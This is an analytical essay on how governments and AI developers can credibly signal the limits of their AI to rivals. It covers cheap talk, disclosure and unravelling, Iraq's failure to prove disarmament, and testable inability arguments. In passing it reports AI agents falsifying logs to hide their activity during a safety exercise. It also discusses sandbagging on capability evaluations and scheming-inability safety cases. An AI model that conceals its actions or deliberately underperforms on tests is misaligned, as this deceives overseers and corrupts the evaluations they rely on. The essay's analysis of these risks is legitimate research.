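# Communicating the limits of AI capabilities to rivals and judging their claims

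## Why rivals cannot simply tell each other what their AI can do

Communicating the limits of AI capabilities is a problem in diplomacy and arms control. A state or AI developer (the sender) wants a rival (the receiver) to believe that the sender's AI cannot do something, or that the sender will not use it in a certain way. The receiver has to decide whether to believe this, usually without access to the systems. A capability claim is any statement about what a party's AI can or cannot do. A capability limit is something the AI cannot do under stated conditions and at a stated date.

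The problem became a practical one for the United States and China in autumn 2026. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with Beijing on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both a day later but used the term AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two announcements. Both quoted passages promise an exchange of views, but neither mentions a way to check what the other side says. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the American aim is to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times,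 2026). President Xi Jinping called for communication and coordination when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). Trump said there that minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When asked what they would consist of, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

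The two sides distrust each other. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that at the official talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser at the time, said that the Chinese view any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". Americans are suspicious too, but they disagree about how to interpret China's statements. China professes more interest in applying AI across its economy than in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Sullivan takes this more or less at face value. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, doubts it and says that China has fallen behind, but not as a strategic choice. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie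 Endowment described a suspicion among Americans in the field that the talk of applications is a "fake out" to hide an AGI programme. Another Chinese statement would probably not bring these informed observers any closer to agreement.

### Private information and cheap talk

The political scientist James Fearon explained why such statements fail as part of a general theory of war. War destroys things both sides value, so there should be some settlement both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks what keeps rational leaders from finding it. Suppose two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each puts its chance of winning at one half, each expects $30 from fighting, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better than war. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from fighting and will accept no less, but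 no split of $100 gives both sides $80. More generally, if the two sides put their own chances of victory at *p* and *r*, their minimum demands in dollars are 100*p* − 20 and 100*r* − 20, which add up to no more than $100 only if *p* + *r* is at most 1.4. Accurate estimates would add up to 1, so the costs of war leave room for some disagreement about relative strength, but a large enough disagreement makes any deal impossible.

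Two rational states with the same facts should reach the same estimate, so Fearon traces the disagreement to private information: what a state knows about its own forces, plans or willingness to fight and its rival does not. Sharing it would reveal a settlement that benefits both, but each state also wants good terms and may get better ones by misleading the other. A state can exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, or hide it to keep the rival from preparing. Either tactic can also be useful in AI. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing claims to be behind and obtains concessions on that basis. This is the American account, and an American developer looking for investors has reasons to talk up a lead.

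A statement is cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. In Fearon's model, state B may announce which interests it would fight for, and state A then decides how much to take. If A took less whenever B sounded determined, B would sound determined even if it would never fight, and A would learn nothing. So A makes the same demand whatever B announces (leaving aside cases in which A chooses its demand at random), and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A foreign ministry's announcement that none of its country's AI models can break into a foreign power grid would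 also be cheap talk.

A costly signal is an act or promise that would hurt the sender more if it were bluffing. Mobilising an army is the classic example, because a state that does not mean to fight will be reluctant to take the risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and defines such signals by the political standing, reputation or money that the sender would lose if it backed down. For example, a developer might let a rival's engineers visit its data centre at a time the engineers choose. A developer that was lying would risk losing much more from the visit than the secrecy an honest one would give up.

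Most examples in the theory of war are signals of strength or resolve, such as mobilising an army. A party claiming that its AI's capabilities are limited needs the opposite kind of signal, because a bluffer would be *stronger* than it admits. To be believed, the party has to do something that such a bluffer would not dare to do.

Cheap talk can still carry information in some settings. Fearon mentions talk that signals a willingness to negotiate seriously, and dealings that recur often enough for a reputation to form. A standing dialogue on AI between Washington and Beijing might develop some of both. Costly signals can also add to the danger of war, since a mobilisation that proves resolve brings the armies closer to fighting.

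### "We cannot", "we will not" and "we did not"

A government that wants to reassure a rival about its AI might make three quite different claims, and evidence for one is nearly useless for supporting the others.

A rival's "we cannot" is a claim about its AI system. Test results are evidence about that claim if the testers tried hard to draw out the system's best performance and tested the right system. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage lists deceptively choosing which model to show auditors among the laboratory frauds that whistleblowers might expose. Even when true, the claim soon goes out of date because it does not cover next year's model.

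A promise not to use AI in a certain way is a claim about intentions, and the system may still be capable of that use. On 19 November, by Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the two presidents agreed that people must have a part in every military decision an AI system makes, and that no AI may carry out a major military action on its own. No test of a model could show whether either country will keep this promise. The promise would be more credible if there were reason to think that breaking it would be difficult or harm the country that did so, or, as Brundage proposes, that others would see a change of plan early enough to react. The two governments also described the agreement differently. The Chinese account that Rediff quotes mentions keeping AI under human control but not military decisions.

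A government that says "we did not" is making a claim about the past. Checking it requires logs, forensic work and a way of establishing who ran which system, and AI agents have already made this harder. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recalls a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built on models from OpenAI, the American developer, penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Washington could have truthfully said that it had not attacked anyone, but it would have been asking Beijing to believe this based on records that the attacking software had tampered with. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government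 may deny an incident because nobody has told it that one occurred.

Saying "it was an accident" will not necessarily calm the victim. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts forgive a human error, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft, more readily than an error by an AI-directed system. Some of the urge to retaliate seems to come from a wish to punish the rival for letting a machine make a lethal decision.

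The dispute over China and AGI shows what happens when listeners confuse these statements. The claim that China is not pursuing AGI is a "we will not". Some leaders of Chinese laboratories have also said that they lack the computing power to reach the frontier, which is a "we cannot". An official in Washington may be fully convinced of the shortage and still have learned nothing about what Beijing would do if it had enough chips.

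### Why missiles were easier

Cold War governments also had secrets and reasons to lie about them, but a trained model is a file, so satellites cannot spot it as they can a missile. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, points out that satellite images give a fair idea of an adversary's weapons and even of the capacity of its data centres. They do not reveal which algorithms run inside or what the resulting systems can do. Outsiders can tell even less when developers keep their best models for internal use. The essay concedes that spies can supply some of the missing information. A state with good sources inside the leading foreign project may know a great deal, but it will rarely say so.

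An AI model can also be copied, so foreign inspectors who watch one being deleted, unlike those who watch a missile being destroyed, can't tell how many copies remain. Models can be copied across borders too. In April 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training on their outputs to reproduce their performance at a fraction of the cost. It did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns. If the accusation is right, limits on what China's laboratories can develop by themselves do less to limit what they can obtain.

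It is also unclear what an inspector would look for, because AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas a warhead has few civilian uses. Brundage observes that the same system can serve harmless and harmful ends. He notes that outsiders find such properties hard to verify even in products as narrow as cars, citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal. An inspector who finds a model writing software for a bank learns what it does that day, but not what else it can do.

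AI abilities are uneven and change fast. A model that finds software flaws experts had missed may still fail at a routine office task, so saying that a country is "ahead" or "behind" tells a rival little. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see multiple races where Americans see one. If so, a country could truthfully call itself behind in general-purpose models while it leads in factory robots. Such statements can also become outdated quickly. The debut of a single model in spring 2026, Mythos by the American developer Anthropic, made any estimate of American cyber capability from the previous winter out of date. Within weeks, it had helped turn a White House with little apparent interest in AI talks with Beijing into one that sought them.

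Owners may not know what their own AI systems can do, and this is the hardest feature to fit into the theory. The states in Fearon's account have private information, meaning they know the truth and may hide it. But a developer that has not yet found a dangerous ability in its model may sincerely say the model lacks it and be wrong. Even a rival that is convinced of the developer's honesty must therefore judge how good the developer's tests were.

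Private companies hold much of what is known about AI capabilities. CSET stresses that these companies lead much of the innovation and that their motives may differ from those of their home state. A diplomat who describes a model is therefore often repeating what a company has chosen to tell the government, and the company may be telling its customers something else. CSET thinks matching messages from officials and executives can make a commitment more credible, but foreign officials who lack the context may misread messages from either group.

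Brundage also notes that proving harmlessness may itself expose secrets, but he still thinks the problem is tractable. He reasons that AI development requires inputs others can track, above all chips, and that adversaries eventually agreed to inspections of nuclear weapons sites and chemical factories. This seems right, but by tracking chips, a rival can estimate only roughly how much AI development the other side could be doing. It needs other evidence to judge what the other side's systems can do.

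### Two ways of being wrong

A receiver that cannot check a claim may err in either direction, and one error is to overestimate the rival. Brundage expects a developer or military that suspects its competitor of skipping precautions to skip some of its own. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, also of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described American policymakers' reasoning as that of a "winner-takes-all race" in which the United States has to accelerate. The most extreme response is a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects the rival to become too strong later. The LessWrong essay argues that the first country to build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might gain an advantage so decisive that no earlier promise would bind it, which gives others a self-interested reason to strike beforehand. The author's personal estimate of the chance of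 such an advantage is above one half. The argument applies whenever the attacker believes the rival is close to superintelligence, even if that belief is false.

Underestimating a rival is also dangerous because the rival's strength deters only those who believe in it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and thought that Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more than Russia did about Japan's untested army, and it also had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses. Japan offered compromises, but Russia made no real concessions, and Japan attacked. Fearon argues that Japan could not simply have told the Russians how strong it was, because they had no reason to believe an announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made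 winning less likely. A state with a powerful cyber capability faces much the same problem today, since a convincing demonstration may show the rival which vulnerabilities to fix.

A state that tries to prevent one of these errors makes the other more likely. If it plays down its AI, it lowers the fear that might provoke an attack but raises the chance that somebody will test it. More openness does not always help either. The LessWrong essay leans towards transparency but warns that a country with a more accurate view of a rival's AI may be more worried than before, and more willing to fight.

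An "AI-enabled adversary" can mean a rival whose own AI is in question or a rival that uses AI to interpret what others tell it, for instance to translate statements, sift intercepted messages or rank warnings. A large state is likely to be both. Just Security argues that technology which increasingly mediates warfare and intelligence could weaken states' ability to send and read signals at all. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a scholar of international relations whom it cites, warns that simplified models of reality can direct attention to indicators that make sense within a given dataset but mislead outside it. This concern applies to sincere statements about the limits of a new AI system, because past crises supply few examples of them. An official in Washington who drafts such a statement has to allow for a reader in Beijing who first sees it as a machine-made summary or a threat score, and an official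 in Beijing has the same difficulty with Washington.

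## Deciding what to reveal, conceal or leave unclear

Before drafting a statement about the limits of its AI, a government or developer has to decide whether to make one at all. It can prove the limit, say nothing, or deliberately keep rivals unsure. Four questions help it choose:

1. Who will receive the information, including parties the sender did not have in mind?
2. What would each of them do if it believed the information?
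3. Would the capability still be useful once rivals knew of it or, if the secret is a weakness, could they exploit it?
4. What will each of them conclude from silence?

The last question is easy to forget because saying nothing feels like the safe default.

### One statement, several audiences

Suppose a government wants to tell a rival that none of its country's AI models can disrupt an electricity grid without expert help. The rival may relax, as intended. But an ally that was counting on a cyber deterrent may look for other protection, a second rival that had held back out of fear may become bolder, and investors in the country's AI companies may question their investment. A confidential channel limits who hears the message, unless it leaks. CSET therefore advises policymakers to consider whether, how and through which channel to reveal a capability.

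Deciding what to reveal is hardest when two audiences would react to the same fact in opposite ways. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, models a nation facing one adversary inclined to attack if the nation is weak and another inclined to attack pre-emptively if the nation is becoming strong. Any proof the nation offers will tempt one of them to attack, so it may do best to offer none. Whether ambiguity works depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

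### When revealing a secret capability pays

Some military capabilities work only while the rival does not know about them, so a state cannot use them to impress the rival. Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. But Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that in long peacetime competitions the political gains from revealing them can outweigh the loss of military advantage. They find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they can duplicate it, which makes losing it matter less, and if the adversary may not be able to respond with countermeasures.

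*Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) discusses an article whose main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Holmes recounts that short-range missiles at first forced the submarines to come fairly close to American shores. Longer-range missiles later allowed them to stay in protected waters near home, and better Western tracking gave the Soviets a reason to keep them there. Both governments had to reconsider periodically what to show and what to hide. An AI developer might have to reconsider this with every new model.

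Holmes also points out that a state can reveal what it can do while hiding how it does it. A navy might show that it can hit a ship from a certain distance but keep the technical data on its missiles and sensors secret. Similarly, a developer could announce that its model finds flaws in a type of software, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and withhold the details. Withholding details protects less in AI than in missile design, because knowing that something is possible may be enough to start a rival working on it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the risk of technology spreading in *Correspondence* (2020), a reply to Green and Long.

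Governments can also use disclosure to mislead. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes revealing just enough about a system to make competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. An article in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of two American stealth aircraft, the B-2 and the F-117, among the successes of selective disclosure against the Soviet Union. However, a government known to use disclosure this way will find it harder to convince others when it truthfully describes the limits of its systems.

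These papers are about strengths. Before revealing a limit, the sender has to ask whether the rival could exploit the gap before it is closed. If a country's defensive AI cannot detect a certain kind of intrusion and the repair will take a year, the country should keep the gap secret. A limit on its offensive AI gives the rival less to exploit, although admitting it may weaken the country's power to deter.

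### What silence gives away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that staying silent may not keep a secret. In their models, a seller has evidence about its product that it can show or withhold but cannot forge. Buyers know this, so they become suspicious when the seller shows nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a party that wants its AI to look weak. Suppose that a party's capability is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chance, that every party knows its level and can prove it without expense or other drawbacks, and that each wants the rival's estimate to be as low as possible. If nobody proved anything, the rival would estimate the average, 2.5, so parties at levels 1 and 2 would gain by proving their level. Once they do, a silent party must be at 3 or 4, and the rival's estimate of it rises to 3.5. A party at level 3 then gains by proving its level too.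 Only a party at level 4, the strongest, has nothing to gain from proof, so the rival can infer its level from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop partway if some parties may have no evidence to show. Suppose half the parties at each level cannot prove their level, and the rival cannot tell which half. Parties at levels 1 and 2 that have proof still show it. The silent parties are those without proof at all four levels, plus those at levels 3 and 4 that withhold it. These six groups are equally large, so the rival's estimate of a silent party is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4) ÷ 6, or about 2.83. This is lower than 3, so parties at levels 3 and 4 look weaker than they are by staying silent. A party at level 2 that can prove its level shows its proof because silence would make it look stronger than it is.

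The result depends on how many parties lack proof:

| Share of parties with no means of proof | Levels that choose silence | Rival's estimate of a silent party |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 only | 4.00 |
| 10% | 4 only | 3.54 |
| 50% | 3 and 4 | 2.83 |
| 90% | 3 and 4 | 2.55 |

Parties at level 3 begin to hide their level once more than a third of all parties lack proof. The strongest party benefits most, because when half lack proof, the rival estimates its level at below 3 when it is actually 4. A level 1 party that cannot prove its level loses, because the rival estimates its capability at almost three times the true level. Weak parties therefore have much to gain from acquiring a means of proof, while strong parties benefit if proof remains difficult.

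Rivals have few accepted ways to prove a limit on AI to each other without exposing secrets, so their situation is probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top. It is also more complicated than the example, because a developer may never have measured a dangerous ability in its model. Such a developer has no result to disclose, and outsiders cannot tell it apart from one that has measured the ability and is hiding the result.

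### Ambiguity as a substitute for arming

Unravelling can fail even when inspectors are cheap and never make mistakes. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may have developed advanced weapons. The small power decides whether to try to acquire them, and later whether to admit inspectors. The big power then decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove that does not want to attack, a hawk that does, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is unarmed. The small power does not know which type it faces.

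An unarmed small power has a reason to keep inspectors out, since an opportunist would attack once it knew the country had no weapons. But an armed one may also refuse inspection. There is a small chance that its leader might pass weapons to terrorists, and a big power shown the weapons may take the display as a sign of such a leader and attack. Inspectors can establish whether the weapons exist but not what the leader would do with them. In this model, refusing inspection therefore does not reveal whether a small power is armed.

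The main result is that inspections can cause a country to arm. When a small power's arsenal is visible, its weapons both help it fight and deter opportunists. If the arsenal is hidden, the big power's decision can't depend on what is in it, so the weapons are useful only if an attack comes. Suppose a weapons programme costs 3 units, has an even chance of succeeding, and would yield weapons worth 10 units in a war. In secret, the programme is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 3 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 60%. With open arsenals, it can be worthwhile even when the chance is lower, because it also prevents some attacks.

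Whether ambiguity helps the big power depends on the cost of the weapons programme. If the programme is so expensive that the small power would not arm even if it could do so openly, the usual case for inspections holds. If it is cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and an opportunistic big power, at least, wants to know whether it succeeded. At costs in between, ambiguity can reduce arming enough that a dovish, hawkish or opportunistic big power would prefer it. The small power may be worse off, because an opportunist sometimes attacks in the mistaken belief that it is unarmed. Ambiguity also deters attack only if others believe the small power might be armed.

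A government that demands proof of a rival's AI limits should take this result seriously, because a rival that expects to be coerced once it proves its weakness has a reason to build the capability before inspectors arrive. The big power in the model cannot promise to leave an unarmed rival alone, but forgoing inspections serves the same purpose. However, the model's big power chooses only whether to attack, while a government unsure about a rival's AI can also speed up its own development. If uncertainty makes it do so, ambiguity is less attractive than Baliga and Sjöström's result suggests.

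### Hiding strength

A strong party that hides its strength gives up the better terms it could get by showing it. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) explains when the advantage of surprise in a possible war is worth that loss.

His example is China's entry into the Korean War. In autumn 1950, when the United States was deciding whether to send forces into North Korea, it judged the risk of Chinese intervention negligible because it saw none of the obvious preparations. In late November American commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had in fact moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, hiding men, animals and equipment by day and authorizing officers to shoot anyone who moved when aircraft appeared. The American offensive of 24 November collapsed under a mass counter-attack. China had gained surprise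 but lost the chance to deter the advance. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought that an early, conspicuous entry might have persuaded the UN command to stop.

In Slantchev's model, one party makes a demand and its opponent either accepts it or goes to war. An opponent that chooses war can first pay to mobilise more forces, which is worth the cost only if the first party is strong. Suppose mobilising costs 15% of what is at stake and reduces the first party's chance of winning by 30 percentage points if it is strong and 10 if it is weak. The opponent should then mobilise if it puts the chance that the first party is strong above (15 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10), or one in four.

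A strong party can exploit this threshold by sometimes making the modest demand a weak party would make. If half of all parties are strong, then by Slantchev's formula the strong ones do this a third of the time. One in four parties making modest demands is then strong, just low enough to keep the opponent from mobilising. Even a rational opponent will therefore sometimes go to war unprepared against a strong enemy.

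A party's failure to show strength therefore does not prove that it is weak. A government whose AI really is limited cannot expect to reassure anyone by sounding modest and holding no demonstrations, because a stronger government planning a surprise would do the same. In the model, when mobilising makes a bigger difference against a strong enemy, the strong party has more to gain from surprise but feigns weakness less often, because its opponent mobilises on slighter suspicion. A strong cyber power has less reason to feign weakness if its rival can cheaply strengthen its computer defences as a precaution.

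### Iraq before 2003

When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, Iraq had lacked significant stocks of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons for over a decade but had failed to convince Washington of this. The fullest account comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion under the former UN inspector Charles Duelfer. He testified in 2004 that the stocks "do not exist", the Arms Control Association reported.

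According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), Saddam Hussein believed that chemical weapons had halted Iranian ground offensives in the 1980–1988 war, and that his arsenal had kept the American-led coalition from advancing further in 1991. After the 1991 defeat, the United Nations imposed disarmament and kept economic sanctions in place. Saddam expected the sanctions to last no more than three years, so Iraq made limited concessions and hid much of what it had. The inspections were more thorough than expected, and in July 1991 he ordered his son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons.

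Iraq kept no proper record of the destruction, and so put itself in the position of the party at level 1 with no means of proof. One of Saddam's advisers later compared the damage done by destroying the weapons secretly with that done by invading Kuwait.

Iraq's next attempt at openness made things worse. On 1 July 1995 it admitted to having produced biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. In August Kamil fled to Jordan, and Iraqi leaders feared that he would tell the UN about hidden documents. Officers spent nearly two days burning about a quarter of the papers, then took the rest by night to a chicken farm that Kamil owned. Iraqi officials announced the "discovery" to the chief UN inspector about an hour before he was due to leave Baghdad. Iraq also had to withdraw its earlier declaration and admit to a larger biological programme. Iraq considered the handover a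 gesture of goodwill, but the inspectors took it as proof that Iraq's highest leaders had organised the deception, and they began to search for documents at sites linked to senior officials. The Survey Group concluded that Iraq learned from this to associate cooperation with more scrutiny, longer sanctions and the threat of war.

Saddam also had Iran in mind, which all the senior Iraqi officials regarded as the country's main enemy in the region. After his capture, he said that to deter Iran he had purposely left it unclear whether he had the weapons, according to a 2004 account by Duelfer that the Acronym Institute reproduced. Baliga and Sjöström cite a study of the regime that says Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had none, but flatly rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought it would embolden his enemies. According to RFE/RL, he kept the secret so well that many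 senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure until late 2002, so an American spy among them could have honestly reported that Iraq might have the weapons.

Iraq therefore wanted to seem strong to deter Iran, even though the United States was prepared to attack it for seeming strong. It could not publicly tell the United States the truth without Iran hearing it too. Iraq did let UN inspectors return before the war, and PBS (2004) reported that Duelfer later called this a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles. But after twelve years of concealment, this was not enough to change American minds.

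Historians disagree about how much of the ambiguity was deliberate. Saddam gave his explanation in captivity, and the Survey Group warned that its detainees feared prosecution and often shifted blame or held back. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) puts more weight on a trap that Iraq had made for itself, in which new admissions and continued denial both made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. Braut-Hegghammer also stresses that Saddam had trouble getting subordinates to do what he wanted. According to the description of a seminar she gave at Harvard's Belfer Center, officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. The Survey Group's evidence partly fits this account, since Iraqi officials later made weapons scientists sign statements, on pain of death, that they had given up their documents.

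Both explanations can be partly right, but they point to different remedies. If Saddam was mainly trying to deter Iran, a confidential assurance to Washington might have helped, provided he could back it up. If the main problem was missing records and frightened officials, even a leader determined to tell the truth could not have proved it. A government that wants to describe its companies' AI faces a similar risk if those companies have kept poor records of their tests or are afraid to report bad results.

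It is also uncertain whether proof of disarmament would have prevented the war. Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly for security, because it feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists. The other holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, in which case such proof might have changed little. David Lake's *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* credits theories like Fearon's with drawing attention to private information and to promises that neither side could trust, but argues that the war should push scholars to study how leaders actually reason. A reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that Washington mainly wanted to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which would have caused a large, rapid shift in the balance of power.

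If that is right, even perfect proof that Iraq had no weapons in March 2003 would have answered only part of the American worry, because Washington also wanted a believable commitment that Iraq would not rearm. The Survey Group found no written plan to revive the weapons programmes, but it concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild them once sanctions ended.

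## Stating a limit in a form that can be tested

A useful claim about an AI's limits is specific enough that both sides know in advance which result would prove it false. If a government tells a rival, "Our AI cannot attack a power grid," the rival has no way to test the claim. Even if the rival obtained a copy of the country's best model and used it to break into a simulated grid, the government could reply that it had meant another model, a model with fewer tools, or a real grid.

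### Rewriting a vague statement

The government can repair its announcement in six steps (the details here are invented):

1. Name the system. "Our AI" becomes "Model A, in the version completed on 1 October 2026, without its filters or its training to refuse requests". The safeguards have to come off for the test because the government could remove them whenever it liked.
2. Name the task. "Attack a power grid" becomes "take control of the switching equipment in a simulated substation network, starting from an office computer on that network".
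3. List the tools and the budget. "The model had standard security software, internet access, and up to 48 hours and $5,000 of computing per attempt." A model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one.
4. Describe the elicitation, which is the effort spent on getting the model to show its best performance. "Eight specialists spent six weeks improving its instructions and tools and training it on similar tasks. They stopped when more work no longer raised its score on practice tasks."
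5. Give the number of attempts and the success rate. "The model made 300 attempts, each on a different network, and never succeeded. At 95% confidence, its true success rate is below 1%."
6. Give the date and the expiry. "Testing ended on 15 November 2026. The claim lapses on 15 March 2027, or earlier if the developer completes a stronger model."

A rival with access to the model could now prove the government wrong. If it ran the test 30 times and the model succeeded three times, the claim would almost certainly be false, because a model with a 1% success rate would do that well only about once in 300 such tests. (The rival would also need proof that the tested model is the one in use.)

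The new claim is much narrower than the original. It does not cover Model B or an attack that starts by deceiving an employee. A government that wants to describe the limits of every model in its country needs a statement like this for each one, including unreleased ones.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, already uses a routine that covers most of these points. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff first adjust a model's tools on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, capping its time and the amount of text it can process. Afterwards they check whether the caps were high enough and whether the model cheated. Most of these tasks involve writing software, so testing a claim about attacks on whole networks requires other tests, such as those the UK AI Security Institute ran on Mythos.

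### The inability argument

Even a carefully specified test uses simulated networks, while the rival worries about real ones. Developers try to close this gap with an inability argument, which is a structured case based on test results that a system cannot cause a given harm. It is a kind of safety case, a type of document Britain formally introduced for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

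Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They use "inability" to mean that a system cannot do something even without safeguards. If the system could do it but safeguards prevent it, the developer is making a control argument instead. Later work sometimes blurs this distinction. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses trained refusals to support a claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". But a government with access to the model could train the refusals away, so a rival should treat them as a safeguard.

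The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, the AI lets a technical non-expert find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Since nobody can safely test this on real infrastructure, the developer chooses proxy tasks, such as finding a string of characters hidden in a computer system. It measures how well non-experts and apprentices do these tasks without the AI, then tests the AI alone or used by non-experts. If the scores stay below the apprentice level, and the tasks are a good guide to real attacks, the developer can conclude that the AI does not create this risk.

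Each step in this argument may fail. The list of scenarios may be incomplete, because governments keep some methods of attack secret and others have not been invented yet. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that an AI that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in others. This makes more sense for crime than for rivalry between states. A model that cannot turn a novice into an apprentice might still let a state's expert hackers attack many more targets at once. Goemans and colleagues list the scale of attacks as a subject for further research.

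The proxy tasks may also mislead, because a developer under commercial pressure or a government that wants to look harmless has a reason to choose tasks its model does badly on.

Elicitation is probably the link a rival will trust least. A limit looks lower than it is if elicitation is weak or if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues want testers to continue until they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement, and want independent reviewers to read the records of individual runs. Even this may not be enough, because a state may have private data, such as a secret collection of software flaws, that would make the model better at attacks than any outside tester could. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds conservatively to allow for such gaps.

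In 2024 they thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag. That judgement needs to be reassessed, because when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it saw the model reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. A model needs such awareness to hold back deliberately, though this is not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol did so.

Goemans and colleagues also point out that their template treats each claim as true or false, and suggest giving each a probability. This would show how weak a long argument can be. If four links each have an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 66%.

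In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to do severe harm while secretly pursuing its own aims. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation to do this, and tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked this combination. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Several of the gaps they found correspond to the steps above. They could not tell whether "AI model" included tools and long-term memory. They also found no justified period for which the argument would hold, although DeepMind was working to give its models some of the abilities in question. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but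 only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

They also challenged the premise about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. If an ordinary mistake can do that much damage without anyone hiding anything, a model may not need great stealth to cause severe harm.

Senders may not be able to use inability arguments for long. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a safety case that includes an inability argument much like DeepMind's, but anticipates that any future version would drop it. A sender whose models have become too capable for this argument has to rely on safeguards and promises.

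### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model fails a task 30 times out of 30. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9.5%. Even a rate this low can matter, because an attacker often needs to succeed only once. With a success rate of 9.5%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.905²⁰, or about 86%.

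More failures lower the bound, though slowly:

| Failures without a success | Highest true success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

To show at this level of confidence that an attacker has less than a 10% chance of ever succeeding, a tester needs about 28 failures for every attempt the attacker might make. Software can easily try again many times. If the rival fears 1,000 attempts, the tester would have to record more than 28,000 failures without a success.

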